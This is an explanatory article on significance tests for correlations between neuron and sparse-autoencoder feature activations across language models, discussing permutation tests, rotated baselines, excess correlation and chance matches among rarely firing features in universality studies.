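# Statistical significance tests for correlations between feature activations across language models

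## Feature correlations and what a significance test says about them

A feature correlation measures how closely the activations of two units, each in a different language model, rise and fall together as both models process the same text. Researchers use such correlations to argue that separately trained models have learned the same things. A significance test gives the probability that a correlation at least this high would occur if the two units were not similar. The main difficulty is defining "not similar", which published studies have done in several different ways.

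A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its many units takes a numerical value, called its activation, on every token. To compare two models, researchers run the same text through both and record the activations. This gives a column of numbers for each unit, with one row per token. The same row must belong to the same token in every column, so *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares only models that split text into tokens in the same way. The models may differ in other respects, and one comparison pairs a six-layer model with a twelve-layer one.

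### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and universality

Neurons are the most obvious units to compare. A neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of its layer's inputs, adding a constant and applying a fixed nonlinear function. Many neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more properties of the text than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Two models could then represent the same property even if no neuron in one has activations that closely match those of a neuron in the other.

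A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units out of many thousands. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the list of a layer's neuron activations on one token. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues gives its unit $i$ the activation

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i ,$$

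where $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ by adding up one fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ per unit, each in proportion to $f_i$:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the activations $f_i$. The second penalty keeps most units at zero on any given token. A unit "fires" on the tokens where it is above zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units on a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on one with 4,096 units. One of its units fires on Arabic script.

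Researchers who compare feature activations across models count both neurons and SAE units as features. The hypothesis that different models learn the same features is called universality. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) count between 1 and 5 percent of neurons as universal across models that differ only in their random initialization. Lan and colleagues propose a weaker form of universality, in which individual features may differ but their geometric arrangement is alike. If universality held widely, findings about the inner workings of one model would carry over to others. Bricken and colleagues add a reason to look for it in SAE features: a feature that recurs across models is less likely to be an artefact of the SAE that found it.

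### From two columns of numbers to a matched pair

Let $x_k$ and $y_k$ be the activations of two features on token $k$, out of $n$ tokens, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The activation correlation is Pearson's coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k}(x_k-\bar{x})(y_k-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}(x_k-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{k}(y_k-\bar{y})^2}} .$$

A token adds to the numerator when both features are above their means or both are below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other below. The coefficient $r$ lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying one feature's activations by ten leaves $r$ unchanged, so it can compare features from models whose activations have different scales. However, $r$ measures only linear dependence. In *Convergent Learning*, an early study of image-recognition networks, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) checked whether this mattered by repeating their matching with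 mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons together with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Neuron 17 in one model therefore has no special relation to neuron 17 in another, so researchers must first find each feature's counterpart. They compute the correlation of every feature in model A with every candidate in model B, then choose pairs from the resulting table.

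Li and colleagues describe two ways of matching features between networks A and B. Best matching pairs each feature in A with the feature in B with which it correlates most highly, so several features in A may share a partner. One-to-one assignment gives every feature a different partner and chooses the pairing with the largest total correlation. Because of this extra constraint, the total can never exceed the total from best matching. The two methods agree on most of the strongly matched units but differ when the networks divide up a subject differently. Suppose, as Li and colleagues do, that one network uses six units for human faces and the other uses five. One-to-one assignment pairs the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one, whereas best matching lets it share a partner.

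Bricken and colleagues use best matching, which pairs each feature with the most correlated feature in the other model. Lan and colleagues start with the same method, but for their main results they drop the pairs in which features share a partner. Best matching always returns a partner, whether or not a counterpart exists. With an SAE of 4,096 features, the reported correlation is the highest of 4,096, so it is high partly because it was selected from so many.

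### One shuffle, and the p-value from many

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of "no similarity" that the researcher hopes to reject. The simplest null hypothesis is that the two features' activations are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. The researcher then chooses a test statistic, a number computed from the data that tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the absolute value of the correlation as an example, but the researcher can use $r$ itself if only positive correlation counts as similarity. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure how similar the features are. By convention,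 researchers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

A permutation test obtains this probability by shuffling. Take two invented features and six tokens:

| Token | Feature in model A | Feature in model B | Model B after one shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 2 (from "cat") |
| cat | 3 | 2 | 1 (from "on") |
| sat | 1 | 0 | 0 (from "The") |
| on | 0 | 1 | 3 (from "mat") |
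| the | 0 | 0 | 0 (from "sat") |
| mat | 2 | 3 | 0 (from "the") |

Both features respond mainly to the nouns, and their correlation is 0.75. The shuffle leaves A's column unchanged and puts B's six values in random order. Each feature keeps the same values, so it fires as often and as strongly as before, but the shuffle breaks the link between the two columns. The correlation after this shuffle is −0.375.

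A researcher repeats the shuffle $K$ times, counts the number $b$ of shuffled correlations at least as high as the observed one, and reports

$$p = \frac{1+b}{K+1} .$$

If 74 of 999 shuffles gave a correlation of at least 0.75, the p-value would be 75/1000, or 0.075. Six tokens have only 720 possible orders, so it is also possible to check them all. Of these, 54, including the original, give a correlation of at least 0.75, and 54/720 is again 0.075. The two features look well matched, but on a text this short their correlation does not meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

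The added 1 stands for the original order. Under the null hypothesis, the original order has no special status among the $K+1$ orders, so the observed score is equally likely to take any rank, ties aside. Without the added 1, a score that no shuffle reached would get a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, consider 30,000 genes, none with a real effect, and 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 genes get p-values of exactly zero, and no later correction for the number of tests can remove them. A comparison of two large SAEs involves a similar number of tests. With the added 1, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles.

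Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that a test with random shuffles stays within its stated error rate if it includes the original order among the shuffles. The proof also requires the shuffles to come from a set where combining any two shuffles, or undoing one, gives another shuffle in the set. The set of all orders meets this condition. A researcher who keeps only shuffles that look well balanced can break this condition and reject true null hypotheses too often.

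### The textbook formula

Under stronger assumptions a formula can replace the shuffling. *Correlation*, a section of a University of Saskatchewan textbook, tests the null hypothesis that the true correlation is zero by converting $r$ into

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and comparing the result with Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The comparison is exact when the tokens are independent observations and the activations follow a normal distribution. For the six tokens above $t$ is 2.27, and the probability of a value that high is 0.043. The formula would declare the match significant where the full count of orders gave 0.075. Activations that are mostly zero, with a few large values, are far from normal, and six tokens are too few for that not to matter.

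A longer text usually makes the shape of the distribution less important, but it doesn't make consecutive tokens independent, and the formula assumes that $n$ counts independent observations. For example, pasting a long text in twice leaves $r$ unchanged but multiplies $t$ by about 1.4, although the second copy contains no new information.

### When shuffling is legitimate

Shuffling makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does require exchangeability, which means that shuffling leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged if the null hypothesis is true. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) shows that under this condition a permutation test has exactly the intended error rate at any sample size and with any test statistic. The condition holds when the tokens are independent draws from one source and the two features are independent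 of each other.

A permutation test assumes that observations are exchangeable, and order in the data can violate that assumption. A feature that stays active through a whole paragraph of French produces a run of high values. Shuffling scatters the run, so the shuffled column no longer resembles activations the model could have produced from real text. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) studies a related problem, testing whether a sequence correlates with its own past, and finds that the test's error rate can be far from the nominal rate even in very long sequences.

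A subtler violation arises when the researcher shuffles, which tests independence, and then announces a result about correlation. Features can be uncorrelated and still dependent. Imagine that half of a text is prose and half is computer code, with the tokens in random order. On prose, both features always take the value 1. On code, each takes 0 or 2, as if by its own coin toss. Their true correlation is zero, yet they are dependent, because both vary only in code. Ritzwoller and colleagues give the large-sample variance of $\sqrt{n}\,r$ for uncorrelated features as

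$$\tau^2 = \frac{E\big[(X-\mu_X)^2(Y-\mu_Y)^2\big]}{\sigma_X^2\,\sigma_Y^2} ,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two activations, $\mu$ their means and $\sigma^2$ their variances. In the shuffled data the corresponding variance is 1. For the prose-and-code features $\tau^2$ is 2, so real correlations scatter more widely around zero than shuffled ones do, and a test for positive correlation that should err 5 percent of the time errs about 12 percent of the time, however long the text. DiCiccio and Romano's remedy, which *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) reviews, is to rescale the correlation by an estimate of its own variability before shuffling. The distinction matters most for weak correlations.

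Rejecting independence is a weak result. Both models process the same text, so two features may be statistically dependent merely because both are inactive at punctuation.

### Four things that could have come out differently

A p-value always refers to an imagined repetition of the study, so its meaning depends on what varies between repetitions. Gurnee and colleagues similarly argue that universality must be measured over some stated variation in the model, the data or the training. In a comparison of features, four things could vary: the text sampled, the features considered, the SAE training run and the model training run.

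The correlations would have been somewhat different with another sample of text. Shuffling tokens accounts only for this sampling variation, and only to the extent that the tokens are independent.

If a researcher picks the best match for a feature from 4,096 candidates and then shuffles only that pair, the test compares the highest of 4,096 scores with scores from a single pair. To account for this selection, the test must repeat the search for the best match in every shuffled dataset.

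SAE training starts from random values, so a second run on the same model can produce a partly different set of features. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found a notable share of features were specific to one SAE. Studies of neurons don't have this source of variation because they don't involve training an SAE.

Model training also begins from random numbers. Bricken and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on two different transformers (the standard architecture for language models), so both the SAE run and the model run differed. When a feature in one SAE had no good match in the other, the SAEs could have divided the same material differently, or the models could have learned different things, and one such pair of runs is not enough to tell which.

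A p-value accounts only for the variation that its test reproduces. Suppose a researcher fixes one pair of features in advance, shuffles independent tokens 999 times and obtains a p-value of 0.001. That is good evidence that these two features in these two models depend on each other over text of this kind. More text would make the result more precise but not more general. Testing whether the match would hold with a new SAE, or whether a third model would have the feature at all, requires training that SAE or model.

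## Neurons in five GPT-2 models: a rotated layer as the baseline

If separately trained models share features, they should share the most when they differ only in their random starting values. Gurnee and colleagues therefore studied such models, expecting the result to give a rough bound on the similarity of models that differ more. They used retrained copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. There were five copies of the small version and five of the medium, all trained on the same data. They also repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M, a small model from a family built for research.

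### Excess correlation

GPT2-medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took one of the five medium models as a reference and computed the correlation of each of its neurons with every neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. They left out padding, line breaks and the marker that begins each text. Each pair of models gives about 9.7 billion correlations. Storing every activation was impractical, so they kept running totals of each neuron's activations and their squares, and of the products of activations for each pair of neurons. These totals are enough to compute Pearson correlations, but they do not preserve individual activations, so shuffling the tokens afterwards would require running the models again.

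Each neuron in the reference model has a best-match correlation with each of the other models. The baseline for judging whether that correlation is high comes from mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model. The layer's activations are multiplied by a matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so each new unit is a random weighted sum of all 4,096 neurons in the layer. This is approximately a rotation. If each neuron is an axis in a 4,096-dimensional space, the new units are axes pointing in random directions. The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, but no rotated unit corresponds to a single neuron.

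Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for commas and one for digits, whose activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. If the reference model has an identical comma neuron, that neuron's best correlation with a unit in the layer is 1. After the layer is rotated by 45 degrees, each unit is an even mix of the two neurons, and the best correlation falls to 0.71. In a rotated layer of 4,096 such neurons, the layer's comma neuron typically contributes about 1/64 of a unit's standard deviation, and the best correlation would be about 0.06. Real neurons are correlated with one another, so real baselines can be higher.

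The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference between the two best matches:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_{j\in N(m)} r_{ij}^{m} \;-\; \max_{j\in N_R(m)} \bar{r}_{ij}^{\,m}\Big).$$

Here $M$ is the set of the four other models, $N(m)$ is the set of neurons in model $m$, $N_R(m)$ is the set of its rotated units, and $r$ and $\bar{r}$ are the correlations with neurons and rotated units, respectively. A neuron whose highest correlation averages 0.79 with real neurons and 0.21 with rotated units has an excess correlation of 0.58. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

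### How many neurons pass

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons pass. The paper reports this share as 1.23 percent, but the counts give 1.27 percent. The share is 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but they leave the question open. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M and GPT2-small have the same number of layers and neurons. They differ in their training text and in several details of design.

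Other results also suggest that the neurons above the threshold are real counterparts. A neuron's best match tends to lie at a similar depth in the other model, although the search covered all layers. The gap between a neuron's highest and lowest best-match correlation across the four models averages 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones, so the matches do not depend on one favourable model. Many universal neurons also have a clear interpretation. The most common kind responds to a single word or part of a word, and for 18 of the 26 English letters there is a universal neuron that responds most strongly to that letter.

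### Why a p-value would not help

Gurnee and colleagues report no p-values. They do not discuss the omission, but with 100 million tokens it makes sense. The textbook formula turns a correlation of 0.001 into

$$t = 0.001\times\sqrt{\frac{10^8-2}{1-0.001^2}} \approx 10 ,$$

and the probability of a value that high under the null hypothesis is less than one in $10^{23}$. Yet at $r = 0.001$ one neuron accounts for a millionth of the variance of the other. No researcher would call them the same feature.

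Correcting for the number of comparisons barely helps, because very small correlations remain significant. The Bonferroni correction, one of the strictest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 9.7 billion pairs, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about $5\times10^{-12}$, which a correlation of 0.00068 ($t = 6.8$) still meets. Including the pairs from all four partner models raises the required correlation only to 0.0007.

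These calculations treat tokens as independent, which they are not. But even if 100 million tokens carried only as much information as one million independent ones, a correlation of 0.007 would still be significant. At this scale almost any two neurons that respond to the same text will be significantly correlated, because hardly any pair will have a true correlation of exactly zero. A significant p-value therefore reveals little about a pair, whereas excess correlation is an effect size that measures how strong the match is.

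### Testing against a minimum correlation

Significance testing can be adapted to assess the strength of an effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes a minimum-effect test, which tests whether an effect exceeds the smallest size of interest instead of whether it differs from zero. The researcher should choose that size before seeing the data and justify it on practical grounds. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) similarly defines a practically significant effect as one large enough to justify introducing a treatment.

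For feature correlations, the practical grounds could come from how a researcher plans to use the match. Someone who plans to reuse an explanation of a neuron in one model for its counterpart in another might require each neuron to account for at least half of the other's variance, which means a correlation of at least 0.71. Someone who only wants a list of candidates to inspect could accept a lower correlation.

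Fisher's transformation provides a simple version of the test. It converts a correlation into $\operatorname{artanh} r = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, whose sampling error is nearly normal and has about the same size whatever the true correlation. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) describes its use in a test for negligible correlations. To test whether a correlation exceeds a minimum $\rho_0$, the researcher computes

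$$z = \left(\operatorname{artanh} r - \operatorname{artanh}\rho_0\right)\sqrt{n-3}$$

and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level if $z$ is above 1.645. With $\rho_0 = 0.5$ and 100 independent tokens, the observed correlation must reach 0.61. With 100 million it need only reach 0.5001, so the test does little more than check whether the observed correlation is above 0.5. The choice of minimum then matters far more than the sampling error.

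This formula applies to one pair chosen in advance. It would need changes to test an excess correlation, because that is an average of differences between best matches. A researcher could instead resample the text, recompute the excess correlation each time and check whether its lower confidence limit is above the chosen minimum.

The claim that most neurons are not universal requires an equivalence test. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains, a non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, because the study may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test takes a sizeable effect as the null hypothesis, so the researcher must produce evidence that the effect is small. Gurnee and colleagues' sample is probably large enough for this. Their data can rule out a strong match for most neurons, but only a match with a single neuron, since another model could represent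 the same property as a combination of neurons.

### What the rotation tests

A layer has a privileged basis if its individual neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary directions in the same space. The rotated baseline tests for this. If neurons were no more alike across models than random mixtures of neurons, the best-match correlations would be similar for real and rotated layers, and excess correlations would be near zero. An excess correlation above 0.5 is strong evidence that the individual neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary direction.

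Rotation mixes the neurons but keeps the tokens aligned, so a rotated unit can have a real correlation with a neuron in the reference model, and the baseline therefore does not estimate what chance would produce. Chance correlations are far smaller. With 100 million independent tokens and normally distributed activations, the highest correlation among 98,304 unrelated candidates would be only about 0.0004. Both terms of the excess correlation come from searching the same number of candidates, so subtraction removes some, but not necessarily all, of the inflation from the search.

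The baseline also cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of the input, because the original and rotated layers process the same text. If two neurons respond to the word "on", rotation spreads one of them over thousands of units and the excess correlation is high, but some of the match may come from the word's presence in both inputs rather than from training. Measuring the input's contribution requires a comparison with untrained networks.

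With some changes, the rotation could yield a p-value. A researcher could draw 999 random rotations and rank the real best match among the 999 rotated ones. The null hypothesis would be that rotating the layer leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. The rotations would have to be exact, because a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has rows that are only nearly perpendicular, and multiplying by it can change the distribution even when a true rotation would not. But this null hypothesis is already known to be false. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function that flattens negative values, so its activations cannot fall far below zero, whereas those of a rotated unit can. With enough text, a test would detect this difference in any model, trained or not, so here too the size of the excess is more informative than its significance.

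### The shape of the activations

The difference in shape also affects the excess correlation. Gurnee and colleagues measured the skew (asymmetry) and kurtosis (which is high when extreme values are common) of the distribution of each neuron's input to its nonlinear function. Both are very high for universal neurons, which are usually inactive and occasionally respond strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single property of the text. For other neurons, the skew is usually about 0 and the kurtosis about 3, as in a Gaussian distribution.

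The paper does not report the distribution of the rotated units' activations, but it is probably close to Gaussian as well. Each rotated unit is a weighted sum of thousands of neurons, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian unless a few terms dominate or the terms are strongly dependent.

A rarely active neuron cannot correlate highly with a Gaussian unit, however well the two agree. Take a neuron that is simply on for a fraction $p$ of tokens and off for the rest. The best possible Gaussian partner would have its highest values on exactly those tokens, and their correlation would be

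$$r_{\max} = \frac{\varphi(z_p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_p$ the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. For a neuron that is on half the time the maximum is 0.80. It falls to 0.59 for a neuron that is on for 10 percent of tokens, 0.27 for 1 percent and 0.11 for 0.1 percent. Two on-off neurons that respond to the same tokens, by contrast, have a correlation of 1 however rarely they are on.

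The shape of a rarely active neuron's activation distribution therefore limits how high its baseline can be. If the neuron is on for 1 percent of tokens and the rotated units are Gaussian, an average best match of 0.77 guarantees an excess correlation of 0.5. A neuron with Gaussian activations has no such limit, so part of the association between universality and heavy tails could come from the measure itself. The size of that part would depend on how close real baselines come to the maximum. In the idealised layer above, the baseline was only 0.06, so the limit would hardly matter.

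One remedy would be to rescale each rotated unit's activations to match the distribution of a real neuron's activations, while keeping their order across tokens. However, this could remove part of the effect that the baseline is meant to reveal, because rare, strong responses may be what makes neurons more meaningful than arbitrary directions. Reporting results for both baselines would show how much of the excess correlation depends on the shape of the activation distribution.

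### How much depends on the threshold

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" for universality. In the published version, they add a graph of how the number of universal neurons changes with the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested the effect of the threshold on five GPT2-small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens from the Pile. The first version of their paper gives these percentages of universal neurons:

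| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The share of universal neurons grows by about a fifth between the first and last checkpoints at every threshold, so the upward trend does not depend on the threshold chosen. But lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share at 300,000 steps by 4.7, so a percentage of universal neurons means little unless the threshold is also given.

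Nandan and colleagues also found that over 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and more than 90 percent in the last two layers. This shows stability within a training run, but it is not an independent replication of the matches, because later checkpoints contain the same neurons after more training.

The 5.71 percent that Nandan and colleagues found is not directly comparable with the 4.16 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2-small. Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models separately and then averaged the percentages, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four models before applying the threshold. A neuron with an excess of 0.7 in one model and 0.4 in the other three counts as universal in one of four comparisons under the first method and is not universal under the second.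 The studies also used different checkpoints and amounts of text.

Nandan and colleagues list their sample size of 5 million tokens as a limitation. That is plenty for a neuron that is often active, since with independent, normally distributed observations, the standard error of a correlation near 0.5 would be about 0.0003. But a neuron that responds to one token in 100,000 would be active only about 50 times in the sample, and its correlations would depend almost entirely on those tokens.

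## Sparse features in two small transformers: chance matches among features that rarely fire

SAE training keeps each feature at zero on almost all text, so it is common for a feature to fire only 50 times in a large sample, which would be unusual for a neuron. Bricken and colleagues, who first matched SAE features across models by activation, report that their features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. When two features fire this rarely, their correlation depends on a handful of tokens.

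### Two transformers that differ only in their seed

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers, A and B, on the same 100 billion tokens of the Pile, with the same settings but different random starting values. They then trained an SAE with 4,096 features on each model's activations, using different tokens for each model. For each feature in A, they found the feature in B whose activations correlated most strongly with it over 40,960,000 tokens. The median correlation of these best matches was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way.

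They also examined four features closely, choosing ones that respond to text a simple program can recognise, such as Arabic script. For each feature, they built a detector that scores how likely a string is to be that kind of text.

| Feature in model A | Correlation with its best match in model B | Correlation with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
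| Base64 (data encoded as text) | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 | 0.55 |

All four features correlate more strongly with their counterparts than with the detectors, partly because the detectors are crude. The base64 detector, for example, also responds to hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature.

Features that fire together may still affect the model's predictions differently, so Bricken and colleagues compared logit weights, which measure how much a feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The two Arabic features have a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two features with an activation correlation of 0.98 have a negative logit-weight correlation. Both fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE and predict the full stop that follows it. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models, and thousands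 of small weights that hardly matter dominate the correlation. When the researchers instead multiplied each activation by the weight of the token that came next, the resulting similarity largely agreed with activation correlation.

They report no shuffled baseline for the matches. The figure for neurons shows that SAE features match more closely than neurons do, but not how closely they would match by chance. The comparison is also not quite like-for-like, since each SAE feature had 4,096 candidates and each neuron only 512.

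### Correlation when almost every activation is zero

Suppose that two features are simply on or off. One fires on $a$ of $n$ tokens, the other on $b$, and both fire on $c$. Pearson's coefficient then becomes

$$r = \frac{nc-ab}{\sqrt{ab(n-a)(n-b)}} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{ab}} ,$$

where the approximation holds if both features are rare and share many more tokens than chance would give them. This special case is called the phi coefficient. The number of tokens has almost dropped out: a million further tokens on which neither feature fires would barely change $r$. The correlation is therefore only as reliable as the firings are numerous, however long the text.

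Real activations also vary in size, which can push chance correlations higher. Two features might each fire on three tokens, with activations of 10, 1 and 1. If they share only the token on which both reach 10, their correlation is 0.98, even though the other four tokens each activate only one of them.

Dropping the zeros does not solve the problem. Two on-off features that each fire on 30 tokens of a long text, 20 of them shared, have a correlation of about 0.67. If a researcher keeps only the 40 tokens on which at least one feature fires, the correlation becomes −0.33, because the tokens on which neither fires have been removed. Keeping only the 20 shared tokens would hide every case in which one feature fires without the other.

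### Chance matches in a table of a billion pairs

This hypothetical example has two models with 32,768 SAE features each and a sample of 30,000 tokens, roughly the number Lan and colleagues used for the Pythia models. Each feature is either on or off and fires independently of all the others, so every match is due to chance.

If each feature fires on three of 30,000 tokens, two features share a token by chance with probability $3\times3/30{,}000$, or 0.0003. One shared token gives a correlation of about 1/3. With 32,768 candidates, a feature has about 10 such matches, and only one or two features in the model have none. Two shared tokens give a correlation of 2/3. The probability of this is about $2\times10^{-8}$ for one pair, but the table contains about 1.07 billion pairs, so about 20 of them reach 2/3.

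The same calculation for other firing counts gives very different results:

| Tokens on which each feature fires | Typical best chance match for one feature | Highest chance match in the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In the first row, about two in three features have a perfect match by chance. In the third row, the best candidate usually shares two of 30 tokens.

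No single correlation threshold works for all these features. A correlation of 0.3 can easily arise by chance when a feature fires three times, but it is overwhelming evidence against independence when the feature fires 300 times. The baseline must therefore preserve each feature's firing rate. Shuffling a feature's activations across tokens preserves it exactly. Replacing the activations with normally distributed random numbers changes it, and so does mixing features by rotation, because the mixtures are active far more often than the original features.

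Some features fire even less often than three times in 30,000 tokens. Bricken and colleagues found a peak in the distribution of firing rates for one of their SAEs at one token in 100,000. Most features with that rate would not fire at all in a sample of 30,000 tokens.

### Requiring a minimum number of firings

The simplest remedy is to leave out the rarest features. Of the 4,096 features in model A's SAE, 168 never fired in 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from further analysis. They considered the second group an artefact of SAE training because almost none of its features had a clear interpretation.

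This exclusion makes up for much of what the missing baseline would have shown. A feature at the cut-off would fire about 41 times in the 41 million tokens. If 4,096 candidates fired equally often and independently, only about one such feature in six would fire on the same token as any of them, and a single shared token gives a correlation of just 0.02. Chance overlap between rarely firing features therefore cannot explain the median correlation of 0.72.

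But rare features do not always fire independently. Bricken and colleagues published their paper with a replication by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, who found that more than half of his SAE's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder weights, and on one input 95 percent of them fired together. The shared direction also appeared in SAEs trained with other random seeds. Matching two such SAEs could therefore produce thousands of high correlations that chance does not explain but that all repeat one pattern, which Nanda could not interpret.

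A researcher can also set the minimum on joint firings. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), which compares features in adjacent layers of one model, treats two features as never firing together if they do so on 10 or fewer tokens. For one pair of layers, this applied to at least 96 percent of feature pairs with 2 million tokens, against 86 percent with 10 million. In the example above, the rule would remove every chance match among features that fire on three or 30 tokens. Among features that fire on 300, the best candidate typically shares 12 tokens and passes, but its correlation is only 0.03. A feature that fires on 10 or fewer tokens can never have a match under this rule, so its absence from the results doesn't show whether the other model has it.

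Any such rule needs a stable definition of firing. The BatchTopK SAE, a common design, keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero, so whether a feature fires on a token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this by giving each feature a fixed threshold, calibrated on 5 million tokens so that the feature fires about as often as before.

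### Changing the coefficient

Several other measures count firings and ignore their strength. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists five for pairs of SAE features, including phi. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. It avoids the outlier problem but not the problem of rare firing. Two features that each fire on three tokens and share one have a Jaccard similarity of 0.20, while two that each fire on 30 and share two have 0.03. When both features fire equally often, the Jaccard similarity is approximately $r/(2-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the features treated as on or off, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the correlation.

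The measures differ more when one feature is broader than the other. Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE with 512 features had one for base64, whereas the SAE with 4,096 had three, including one mainly for letters and one mainly for digits. Suppose one model's SAE has a single base64 feature and the other model's SAE splits the same tokens equally between two. The broad feature then has a correlation of 0.71 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 with either narrow one. The overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of times the rarer feature fires, is 1 because the broad feature fires wherever the narrow one does. However, it is also 1 for any feature that fires only once, provided the other feature is active on that token.

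To trace how features split, Bricken and colleagues used a related measure that takes firing strength into account. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine similarity of the activations twice, once over the tokens where the first feature fires and once over the tokens where the second fires, and kept the higher value. This measure has the same weakness for features that fire only once, and they left the rarest features out of this analysis too.

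Simple matching, another measure on the list, is the share of tokens on which both features fire or neither does. It is useless for features that rarely fire, because two features that each fire three times in 30,000 tokens, and never together, still score 0.9998.

Rare firing can also make features look more distinctive than they are. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as novel if its best Jaccard similarity with a reference set of SAE features is below 0.1. For each feature, the study also drew 20 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the set on which the feature fires. The best similarity for these random sets was routinely below 0.1 too, so rarity accounted for part of the apparent novelty. The real features overlapped with the reference features more than the random sets did.

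Rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its position in the sorted list, is often used to reduce the effect of outliers. When nearly all activations are zero, the zeros tie for one low rank and the firings all rank near the top, so the result is close to the phi coefficient. For the two features with activations of 10, 1 and 1, the correlation drops from 0.98 to about 0.33. This is more sensible, but chance produces the same value for features that fire three times, so a baseline that preserves firing rates is needed whichever coefficient is used.

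### Exact tests on shared firings

For on-off features, a researcher can calculate the p-value without shuffling. If the features fire on $a$ and $b$ tokens and every arrangement of those firings is equally likely, the probability of sharing at least $c$ tokens is

$$P(C\ge c) = \sum_{j\ge c}\frac{\binom{a}{j}\binom{n-a}{b-j}}{\binom{n}{b}} .$$

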